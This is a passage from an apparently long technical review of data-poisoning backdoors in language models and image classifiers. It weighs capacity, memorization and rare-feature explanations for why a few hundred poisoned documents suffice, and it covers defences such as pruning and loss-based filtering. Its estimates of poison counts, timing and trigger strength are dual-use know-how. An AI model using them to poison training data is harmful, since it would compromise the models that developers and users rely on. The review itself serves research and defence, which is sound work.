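for N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of V. In their main setting, V was 2,048 and S was 64, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing.

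At that rate, the smallest model of Souly and colleagues, with 600 million parameters, could hold about 2.2 billion bits. Each of its poisoned documents contained between 400 and 900 random tokens, or about 650 on average, from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. A random token from that vocabulary carries 17.6 bits. Storing the gibberish from 250 documents word for word would therefore take

250 × 650 × 17.6 ≈ 2.9 million bits,

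which is 0.13% of the model's capacity. For the model with 13 billion parameters, it would be 0.006%.

The backdoor itself needs far less capacity, because a model can produce gibberish without remembering any particular passage of it. The model only has to recognize the trigger and then spread its predictions over the whole vocabulary. A few hundred bits might be enough to specify this behavior, although nobody has measured it.

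These figures are an illustration. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of at most 20 million parameters, trained on the same data many times. On two of their largest datasets, the models reached only about 80% and 55% of the plateau, and Morris and colleagues expected more passes to bring them closer. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes a similar effect in work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. The models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Models usually train on each document in a pretraining corpus about once, so much of their nominal capacity may be unavailable for storing any single document.

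However, a large error in the capacity estimate would not change the conclusion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and even at 1 bit per parameter the gibberish would take up only 0.5% of the smallest model's capacity.

Spare capacity explains little about how many poisoned documents the attack needs. Gibberish from 100 documents takes up less room than gibberish from 250, yet the attack failed at every model size with 100, so lack of room cannot be the reason it failed.

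### Models that cannot hold their data

Comparing the poison with a model's total capacity makes the spare-capacity explanation look stronger than it is, because the clean data take up the same capacity. If a good language model has a perplexity of 8 on ordinary text, each token carries an average of log₂ 8 = 3 bits that the general patterns of language do not predict. Training on 20 tokens per parameter then supplies 60 such bits per parameter, about 17 times what a parameter can store. This ratio is the same for small and large models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

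Many models in use are much fuller than this. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the same estimate, its pretraining data was about 1,500 times its capacity. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model from the same Llama 3 family during fine-tuning, and a hundred poisoned examples were still enough to plant a backdoor.

Language models of this kind are therefore not overparameterized in the classical sense, which is the main difficulty for the capacity explanation. Manoj and Blum's guarantee of a working attack assumes a learner that fits all its training data, clean and poisoned, but pretraining does not produce such a learner. Morris and colleagues also found that an ordinary passage leaves hardly any trace in a model this full. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 171 million passages, or roughly seven tokens per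 parameter, and tried to tell from its loss whether a given passage had been in the training set. The test scored 54.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

One reply to this difficulty is that a full model can still make room for a short rule that lowers the loss a lot. Experiments on real text by Morris and colleagues lend this some support. Their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, the models stored less about individual passages and more of the patterns that passages share. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model with no room left for separate passages has to save space by sharing information between them.

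The poison is a shared pattern of this kind. Suppose a rule takes 500 bits to store and reduces the loss on each poisoned document by 50 bits (both numbers are guesses). Most of the reduction comes from the first few random tokens, which would have a very low probability under a model without the rule. Ten documents are enough to offset the storage, and 250 documents save 25 bits of loss for every bit stored. Memorizing one document's gibberish word for word takes about 11,400 bits and saves the same amount, once, so the rule is a much better use of scarce space.

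If competition for space determined whether a model learned the poison, the attacker would need more poisoned documents as the clean data grew. The model would keep whichever patterns reduced its total loss most per bit of storage. Doubling the clean text would double the reduction from every pattern in it but leave the reduction from the poison unchanged. The attacker would then have to double the poison too, keeping it a fixed fraction of the data.

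Souly and colleagues' runs with half and double the usual data are a test of this. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, or about 8, 17 and 33 times its capacity by the estimate above. The backdoor emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents each time. If it had required a fixed fraction of the data, that number would have risen fourfold from the smallest dataset to the largest. Perhaps the attacker's rule reduces loss so much that the model would learn it even if far more patterns competed for the same capacity, or perhaps gradient descent does not allocate capacity this way. In either case, available capacity does not determine the number of poisoned documents needed.

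### Changing complexity directly

A more direct approach is to restrict what a model can learn and see whether the backdoor suffers before the clean task does. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, did this with image classifiers, mostly simple ones with a single best setting of the weights. They trained them to minimize

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on large weights

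Raising β from 0 to 1 gradually introduces the poison. A faster drop in the loss on triggered test inputs means the classifier learns the backdoor more easily. Increasing λ regularizes the classifier by restricting it to smaller weights.

Strongly regularized classifiers generally learned the backdoor slowly. With some settings, they still classified clean images well but mostly ignored the trigger, even though the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data. This supports one part of the capacity explanation, namely that a model can be flexible enough to learn the clean task but not the backdoor as well. Fewer settings produced this result when the trigger was larger or more visible.

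A short argument by Manoj and Blum helps to explain both findings. Suppose training requires a score of at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. If w·x is the score of a negative input x, and the attacker adds a trigger η and labels the result positive, the weights must satisfy

w·x ≤ −1 and w·(x + η) ≥ 1

Subtracting gives w·η ≥ 2, so the length of w must be at least 2 divided by the length of η. A small trigger therefore requires large weights, and limiting the weights can rule out a backdoor that uses one. In the three-number example above, the backdoor lengthened the weight vector from 1.4 to 10.1. Cinà and colleagues also saw the weights of their linear classifiers grow as the classifiers learned the backdoor.

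In both cases, though, the restriction penalizes large weights without reducing the number of weights in the classifier. The results of these experiments depend on how much the penalty increases when the model learns the attacker's rule, and that increase can be large even if the model has many unused parameters.

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two neural networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted the trigger to make the network assign each image to the next class in the list. This was harder than the usual goal because the network had to recognize the original object as well as the trigger.

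| Network | Passes through the data | Attack success with 5% poison | Attack success with 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10 | 42% | 88% |
| ResNet50 | 10 | 72% | 94% |
| ResNet18 | 50 | 53% | 89% |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 81% | 95% |

Clean accuracy was above 95% throughout. The larger network was easier to poison, as the capacity explanation predicts. But both networks have millions of parameters for a few thousand photographs, so the smaller one seems unlikely to have run out of capacity. ResNet50 was also better at the clean task, which suggests that it learned more from the same images.

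The amount of poison made a bigger difference than the size of the network. With ten passes, tripling the poison more than doubled the attack's success rate on ResNet18. Repeating a smaller set of poisoned images was less effective. Fifty passes at 5% poison expose the network to poisoned images more often than ten passes at 15%, but the attack succeeded 53% of the time with the first setup and 88% with the second. Variety among the poisoned examples seems to help the network learn a rule that carries over to new images, an effect that could not be predicted from the number of available parameters.

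For language models, *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* applies the same idea as a defence, with training strategies that keep a model from fitting a poisoned dataset too closely. Pruning also reduces capacity, by removing some of a trained network's weights. *Patronus* (2025) tests pruning, among other defences, against NeuBA, an attack that plants a backdoor in a pretrained model before someone else fine-tunes it. On film reviews, pruning cut the attack success rate from 75.9% to 14.6%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The rate for an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs was 8.0%, so little of the backdoor remained.

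We would expect this if the backdoor occupied weights that the clean task hardly used. On a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets, however, pruning lowered the rate only from 87.9% to 55.5%, while the rate for an unpoisoned model was 30.9%. Much of that backdoor must therefore have depended on weights that pruning did not remove.

Pruning an existing backdoor also does not show how many poisoned examples a smaller network would have needed. Measuring that would require training networks of different sizes on the same clean data, including some small enough that performance on the clean task begins to drop, and finding the number of poisoned examples each one needs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares model sizes but does not isolate capacity in this way. To save computing power, it trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 15, 40 and 100 billion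 tokens respectively, or about 25 tokens per parameter, so all three used about the same share of their capacity.

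## Memorization of rare examples

The memorization explanation gives a reason why a network with room to store an odd example would do so. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked why image classifiers fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including plainly wrong ones, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new images right. His answer is that a classifier has to fit odd examples to do well on rare inputs. If so, a training method tuned for accuracy will also fit an example that an attacker has deliberately mislabelled.

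### Why it pays to fit a single odd example

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i.

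A training set drawn from such a mixture will contain only one example of some groups. If the rest of the data give little indication of that example's label, the classifier can get the group right only by adopting the label of that one example.

The benefit of fitting a rare example depends on how common its group is. If the group's frequency is about 1/n, fitting the example lowers the error on new inputs by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer, the example is an outlier, and fitting it barely lowers the error. But a single example isn't enough to determine how common its group is, so an algorithm that avoids fitting outliers will also fail to fit useful examples.

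Feldman defines the memorization score of a training example i, with input x and label y, as

mem(i) = P(the model gives x the label y, with i in the training set) − P(the model gives x the label y, with i removed)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If models assign a photograph of an unusual bird its given label in 95% of training runs that include it and 15% of those that don't, its score is 0.80. A typical photograph might get 99% and 98%, a score of 0.01, because models can learn its label from the other photographs. The average score over a training set is, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

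The cost of not fitting these examples appears in Feldman's main theorem:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a group, and E is the average over the frequencies that groups can have. A group appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the groups that appear exactly once.

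A small case has 1,000 training examples drawn from a mixture of a kind that Feldman also uses. Half of all inputs come from 500 groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 groups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. About 184 of the more common groups and 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once. Of all new inputs, 18.4% fall in those 184 groups and only 0.05% in those 500, so τ₁ is 0.1845/684, or about 0.00027. With two equally likely labels, a classifier that guesses on all 684 examples gets 342 wrong, which adds 342 × 0.00027, or about 9 percentage points, to its error. Someone who knew the frequencies could ignore the 500 very rare examples with almost no increase in error, but the training data do not contain that information, so the best policy is to fit all 684.

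For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A classifier that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes. This extra error almost disappears if no groups have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the argument depends on the data having a long tail of rare groups.

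The argument needs one more assumption for real images, because exactly the same photograph rarely appears twice. The model's output on one member of a group has to be correlated with its output on the others, which Feldman calls coupling. He shows that coupling holds for high-dimensional linear classifiers when the groups are sufficiently distinct, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks.

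### How much image classifiers memorize

Measuring the score directly means removing each example in turn and retraining many times, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Each classifier was trained on a random 70% of its dataset, so every image was in the training set of some classifiers and missing from that of others. Comparing these two groups for each image let them estimate every image's score from the same set of classifiers.

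On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and merely unusual photographs. Removing them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images therefore contributed only slightly more to accuracy than average. This is consistent with useful rare examples being mixed with useless ones, but it also means that networks memorize a great deal for a modest gain in accuracy.

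The better evidence comes from pairs of training and test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which including one memorized training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. When the team removed all the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. The pairs with the strongest influence were usually near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so careless data collection explains part of the effect, but more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence than these.

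These figures describe image classifiers from 2020 that were trained on the same images many times. Later evidence from differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each update, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed, in theory and in small networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, that models trained this way make markedly more errors on long-tail examples than on the data as a whole.

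The score also applies to language models. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a review of memorization research, points out that any measure of how well a model predicts a text can replace label accuracy. It also cites experiments on text datasets in which many training examples had an outsized effect on a few specific test examples.

### A mislabelled example as a rare group

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to call one particular dog a cat, and adds a similar photograph labelled "cat" to the training data. To the training algorithm, this photograph could be the only example of a rare group of doglike cats. As Usynin and colleagues put it, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. An algorithm that fits the useful examples will therefore also fit the attacker's.

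In Feldman's theorem for noisy labels, ignoring a single example raises the expected error by τ₁ times a margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If there are two classes and 95% of labels on such examples are correct, the margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so fitting every label is still the best policy. The attack works because honest labels are correct often enough to justify this policy, which also fits the poisoned labels.

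This argument fails for a target with many correctly labelled neighbours, because their labels indicate the correct one. Feldman notes that memorizing a wrong label in such a group is unnecessary and can do harm. A large network may still fit the mislabelled photograph, but it is less likely to mislabel other photographs of the same dog as a result.

For narrow goals, the explanation therefore predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how many clean examples resemble the target. Adding unrelated clean data should make no difference. But if the added data come from the same mixture as the original dataset, the number of clean examples resembling the target grows too. A group with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 has one member on average in a dataset of 50,000 and twenty in a dataset of a million. One poisoned example may then no longer be enough.

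In the simplest image case, the attacker can add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label. The random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues suggest that one poisoned image per target would be enough, although training would use that image again on every pass through the data.

If the attacker has only a photograph similar to the target, success depends on how much training on it changes the model's output on the target. Feldman and Zhang found pairs in which one training image can decide whether the model classifies a different test image correctly. These training images helped the classifier, and Feldman and Zhang did not test them with wrong labels. A wrong label would plausibly push the output on the paired test image away from the correct class. However, the pairs included only 8.9% of CIFAR-100 test images and 2.9% of ImageNet's, so most test images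 do not depend this much on any one natural training image. An attacker might do better by choosing a poisoned image to suit the target than by relying on chance resemblance.

Memorization suits narrow goals because the attacker only needs the network to give the wrong output on the memorized example and its closest neighbours. The rest of the network's behaviour can stay the same, which keeps accuracy on clean inputs high.

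### Inserting a fact into a language model

A language model usually trains on each document once, so inserting one document is a much weaker intervention than adding one image to an image classifier's training set. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such insertions in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints, and replaced part of an ordinary training sequence with each passage. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical words or as paraphrases.

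To test the model, the team gave it the start of a sentence and measured the log probability of the phrase that completed it. Some test sentences were copied from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. In every case, the probability jumped soon after the model trained on the passage, then fell. The jumps accumulated with repeated exposures. The jumps were largest for the original sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements.

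The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. The gains did not clearly differ between checkpoints that had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. For an attacker, this means clean data seen *before* the poison did not weaken the immediate effect of an exposure.

Clean data seen afterwards did. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its last peak, Chang and colleagues found that

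R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

Each doubling of elapsed time therefore removes about the same share of the original gain. The paper calls this a power law, though the formula is logarithmic. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. At the earliest checkpoint, *a* for the original sentences was 0.26 when the model had seen identical copies and 0.20 when it had seen paraphrases. Identical copies produced bigger jumps, but the two methods reached a similar level by the end of the experiment. Smaller batches also produced bigger jumps and faster forgetting.

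If the line continues downward, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold, a longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. Beyond it, each gain has disappeared before the next one arrives. This has an awkward consequence for the constant-count result. If N exposures are spread evenly through a corpus of n tokens, the interval between them is n/N. Keeping that interval below a threshold g requires

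N > n/g

so the number of exposures must grow in proportion to the corpus. The attacker would need a fixed fraction of the data.

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues trained into their models show no sign of such a threshold. With 250 poisoned documents, the average interval between them was about 48 million tokens for the smallest model and about a billion for the largest, yet the attack worked in both. Either the threshold for that behaviour is longer than a billion tokens, or a backdoor does not fade the way a fact does.

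Facts may also not fade completely. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned PaLM-8B on false statements that contradicted what the model already knew, which is closer to a real attack than inventing a Martian government. Forgetting was fast at first, then levelled off, and the model retained some of the main keywords even after only ten presentations. If this plateau also occurs in pretraining, extrapolating the line to zero exaggerates the loss. The false statements also changed what the model made up in answer to logically unrelated prompts, so the insertion was less narrow than an attacker would want.

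A model can retain nothing useful from a single exposure to a new fact. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) compared inserting a fact once with inserting ten paraphrases of it. In models near the end of pretraining, a fact inserted once was less probable after further training than it had been before the insertion. These late models also learned new facts worst, whereas Chang and colleagues saw little difference between stages of pretraining. Part of the disagreement may arise because Chang and colleagues compared the immediate gain from each exposure, while the other experiment measured what remained after further training.

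### Copies, corpus size and model size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurements of how many copies of a text a language model needs to memorize it. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, assigning each text at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing performance on the inserted texts with performance on those left out shows what the model learned from the copies, much as Feldman's score compares models trained with and without an example.

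The number of copies needed depended on what the model had to do:

| Test | Copies at which an effect appeared |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy on inserted questions from three benchmarks (models trained on 100 billion tokens) | 1 |
| Lower loss on inserted Wikipedia passages (8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) | 4 |
| Verbatim reproduction of those passages | 16 |
| Nearly 100% accuracy on a missing biographical detail, given most of the biography (8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) | 16 |

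Accuracy on the biographies was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. This matters for a narrow attack because users who ask about a person will seldom supply the rest of the poisoned text. Varying the wording may help the attacker. When the biographies were repeated many times, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased versions recovered more from a name alone than one trained on exact copies.

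On nearly every task, the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their two corpus sizes show the direction of the effect, but they do not establish that a corpus five times larger requires five times as many copies. Even so, an attacker who wants to plant a fact should expect to need more copies in a larger corpus, rather than a constant number.

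Several differences could explain why Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution. Their poisoned documents all taught one simple behaviour, while the models in *Hubble* had to learn separate wording or details from each text. Their pass-or-fail test could also have hidden a gradual weakening of the backdoor, and they mostly used the larger corpora to train larger models. Neither team put a fact and a backdoor into the same models, which would be the cleanest comparison.

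Memorization of inserted texts depended heavily on when the model trained on them. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model had not retained the texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter. The model memorized more when the texts were placed in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout. An attacker who publishes text on the web usually cannot control when a model trains on it, so the same number of copies could produce quite different results.

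Larger models need fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Hubble* memorized more than the smaller one at every number of copies, and *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier studies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorization grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds a similar amount. The difference can appear even between small models. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reproduced random passages from its training data too rarely for a stable comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

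Model size and corpus size therefore have opposite effects on the memorization of planted facts. None of these experiments tested whether the two effects balance at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why stored examples do not make a backdoor

A backdoor has to generalize, so memorizing the poisoned examples is not enough. The models in *Hubble* learned the test questions inserted into their training data but, with small exceptions, did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, they did worse on the partner of a memorized sentence than on unseen sentences. They had apparently applied the memorized answer to the partner, where it was wrong. That spillover could serve a narrow goal, but it does not amount to a rule that works on any prompt.

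The models in the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues must have learned such a rule from what the poisoned documents had in common. The team sampled new random tokens for each document, so memorizing the gibberish in one could not help the models predict the gibberish in another. The backdoor also worked after unfamiliar passages.

Feldman's score leads to the same conclusion. If one poisoned document were removed from a successful attack with 250, the model would still learn from the other 249 to produce gibberish after the trigger. The removed document's effect is close to zero, so by this definition the model has not memorized it. Only removing most of the documents would make a large difference. Storage also makes it hard to explain why the attack with 100 documents failed. Each document was a complete example of the attack, so if storing one were enough, the attack should have succeeded.

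Image classifiers have more chances to memorize each poisoned example individually, because they train on it many times. A greater variety of poisoned images is harder to fit without using the trigger, which may be why variety helped more than repetition in experiments by Cinà and colleagues.

The long-tail argument could still cover backdoors if all inputs with the trigger counted as a single rare group, because coupling would then carry the attacker's output from the poisoned examples to new triggered inputs. But these inputs share only the trigger, and most of their content looks like clean data. They form a group only if the network's internal representation gives the trigger more weight than everything around it, and the long-tail argument does not explain how training produces such a representation.

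## Learning a rare feature that predicts perfectly

The third explanation is based on how gradient descent learns a feature that is rare but perfectly predictive. If nearly every poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, a few hundred examples may be plenty.

### A trigger with its own weight

The argument is easiest to follow in a toy model, though it leaves out most of what happens in a real network. The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a score f into a probability, here the probability of the source class, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). It has already learned to give clean source inputs a score of 5. Each input also has a trigger coordinate, which is 1 in the m poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The weight on this coordinate, w, starts at zero. A source input with the trigger has a score of 5 + w, which the attacker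 wants to make negative.

The training program makes one pass through the data, one example at a time. A poisoned example changes w by

−η × σ(5 + w)

where η is the learning rate. The gradient for w contains the trigger coordinate as a factor, so a clean example does not change w at all. The first poisoned example lowers w by 0.993η, nearly the full learning rate, because the classifier gives the attacker's label a probability of only 0.7%. The steps shrink to 0.5η as the score approaches zero. Adding them up, the number of poisoned examples that cancels a clean score of M is

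m ≈ (M + 1 − e^(−M)) / η

For M = 5 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 60 poisoned examples. It does not include the number of clean examples, so 60 are enough whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion.

A stronger trigger reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. If the trigger coordinate is a instead of 1, each poisoned example moves w by a times as much, and a triggered input then multiplies w by a again. That number is therefore proportional to 1/a², so doubling the trigger's strength cuts it from 60 to 15.

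The toy model also predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the measured effect is weaker. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a sixteenfold higher learning rate cut the number only from about 90 to 20. Adding layers to the toy model would not fix this, because in any model, one step at sixteen times the learning rate changes the weights about as much as sixteen ordinary steps, as long as the steps are small and only poisoned examples matter.

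Two things could weaken the effect. A higher learning rate also enlarges the steps from clean examples, which may undo some of the attacker's progress. The model may also need a minimum variety of poisoned examples to learn what they have in common, however large the steps. A fixed minimum of 15 examples, plus 75 divided by the learning-rate multiplier, would match both measurements, but this is little evidence for such a minimum because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match almost any two data points.

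### Weight decay brings the fraction back

The constant count depends on w keeping everything it has gained. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion, ηλ, at each step. The trigger's weight then loses ground during all the clean steps between poisoned examples. If m of a run's n steps are poisoned, the weight stops growing when its average gain per step equals its average loss:

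(m/n) × η × σ(5 + w) = ηλ × |w|

Since σ is always below 1, the weight can never settle above m/(λn), which depends on the poison fraction. It takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to reach this balance. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, that is 100,000 steps, and evenly spaced poisoned examples bring w to −5 at these counts:

| Steps in the run | Poisoned examples needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 64 | 0.6% |
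| 100,000 | about 115 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The number of examples needed is nearly constant in short runs, but in long runs it is a fixed fraction of the training data. Pretraining may well be a long run. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 1/(ηλ) is about 33,000 updates, whereas Pythia's pretraining took 143,000. So the toy model alone does not predict that language models need a constant number. A direct test would be to lengthen a training run at several strengths of weight decay while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same.

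### Adam and rare gradients

Large networks usually train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. It keeps a running average G of the weight's gradient g, and another, V, of its square:

G ← b₁G + (1 − b₁)g

V ← b₂V + (1 − b₂)g²

w ← w − η × G/√V

Suppose the trigger has not appeared for so long that both averages have faded to almost nothing. A poisoned example then sets G to (1 − b₁)g and √V to √(1 − b₂) × g. The size of the gradient cancels out of the ratio G/√V, which is about 3.2 with the common settings b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.999. G takes a few dozen steps to fade, and w keeps moving as it does, by about 32η in total.

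At a learning rate of 0.001, a score of 5 therefore takes about 160 poisoned updates to overcome, whereas plain gradient descent would need about 6,000 at the same rate. A batch with one poisoned example moves w as far as a batch with fifty, so the attack's success in this toy model depends almost entirely on how many updates contain any poison.

The Pythia experiments do not fit a rule this extreme. Packing poisoned sequences more densely into batches did make the poison less effective, but the number needed was about the same whether batches held an average of one poisoned sequence or fifty. Under the toy model's rule, it should have been far higher with fifty.

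A likely reason is that clean text also uses most of the weights that the poison changes. V then mainly reflects clean gradients, so a batch with twice as much poison moves those weights about twice as far. Poison raises V, and so limits its own effect, only when it makes up a large part of the batch. This would account for both results, though nobody has checked it by recording V during a poisoned run. This explanation also suggests that a real trigger seldom has a weight that nothing else uses.

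### Learning from very few examples

Experiments with image classifiers confirm that networks learn rare features. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added artificial patterns, some of them very small, to a few training images of one class. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), the last two with 60,000 small greyscale images each. The networks learned to associate the patterns with the class, even though the patterns were unrelated to what the images showed.

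In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) tested whether a network learns a feature that appears in only one training image. They put a tiny letter A in the corner of one image, trained a network, and then added either the same letter or a random patch of the same size to other images of that class. They repeated this for 100 training images in each dataset. In the five strongest cases on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the letter raised the average probability of the class by 4 to 6 percentage points more than a random patch did. For some training images the letter had no such effect, and the result varied with the random seed. Standard measures against overfitting did not prevent networks from learning the letter.

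A shift of a few points is far too small for a backdoor. These are also the largest effects out of a hundred, and the test images already belonged to the class, so the letter did not have to overcome any contrary evidence. Still, the experiment shows that learning from a rare feature starts with the first example. The same is true in the toy model, where each poisoned example contributes a small step and learning the trigger requires no minimum number of examples.

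### How early networks learn triggers

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, compared the average loss on clean and poisoned images as networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested nine attacks, each with 10% of the images poisoned. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was almost zero after two passes. The more successful attacks had the faster drops. Li and colleagues argue that the poisoned images are easier to learn because the attacker has added an explicit link between a pattern and a class, whereas any ordinary dataset contains hard images that take many passes to learn.

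"Fast" here means faster than the clean task. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, so the network sees the trigger 10,000 times in two passes, which doesn't show that 100 exposures would be enough. The tests with less poison are more informative. With 250 images poisoned (0.5% of the dataset), four of six attacks succeeded almost every time, and Li and colleagues report that some of the stronger attacks can work with only 50 or 100 images. The network still trained on each of those images many times.

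Their defence against backdoors provides a different kind of evidence. Early in training, it sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, most of which should be poisoned. Later it raises the loss on these images to make the network unlearn the link between trigger and class. This worked even when half the dataset was poisoned. In a dataset of 50,000 images, unlearning 500 was enough to remove what the network had learned from 25,000. If the network had memorized the poisoned images one by one, the other 24,500 would have been unaffected, so they must have depended on a shared feature.

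When training includes random cropping and similar changes to the images, a network can learn a small patch more slowly than the clean classes and still end up with a working backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that an attack can only work if the network learns its trigger easily. They trained without such changes because these interfere with triggers.

Networks also learn many clean images quickly. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and found that some clean images had losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold could separate the two groups. Most of the images with the lowest losses were still poisoned, so they repeatedly retrained a network on the half of the suspect images with the lowest loss, while making it unlearn the images that looked clean. The resulting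 network specialized in detecting the trigger, and they used it to filter the dataset. They found it much easier to train a network to recognize poison than to recognize clean data, as we would expect if the trigger is simpler to learn.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

If the training program can't distinguish easy clean images from poisoned ones, a trigger may be just one more feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) take this view in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the classifier more likely to predict "cat". Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to another ImageNet picture can make a classifier predict "tennis ball", because it learned that association from the original dataset.

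What sets a backdoor apart, they propose, is its strength. Let g(k) be the average output for the given label on new examples with a certain feature, after training on a dataset that contains exactly k examples with it. The feature's strength is the change that one more example brings:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding a picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more picture with sky changes little. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest of all features that occur in the same number of training examples.

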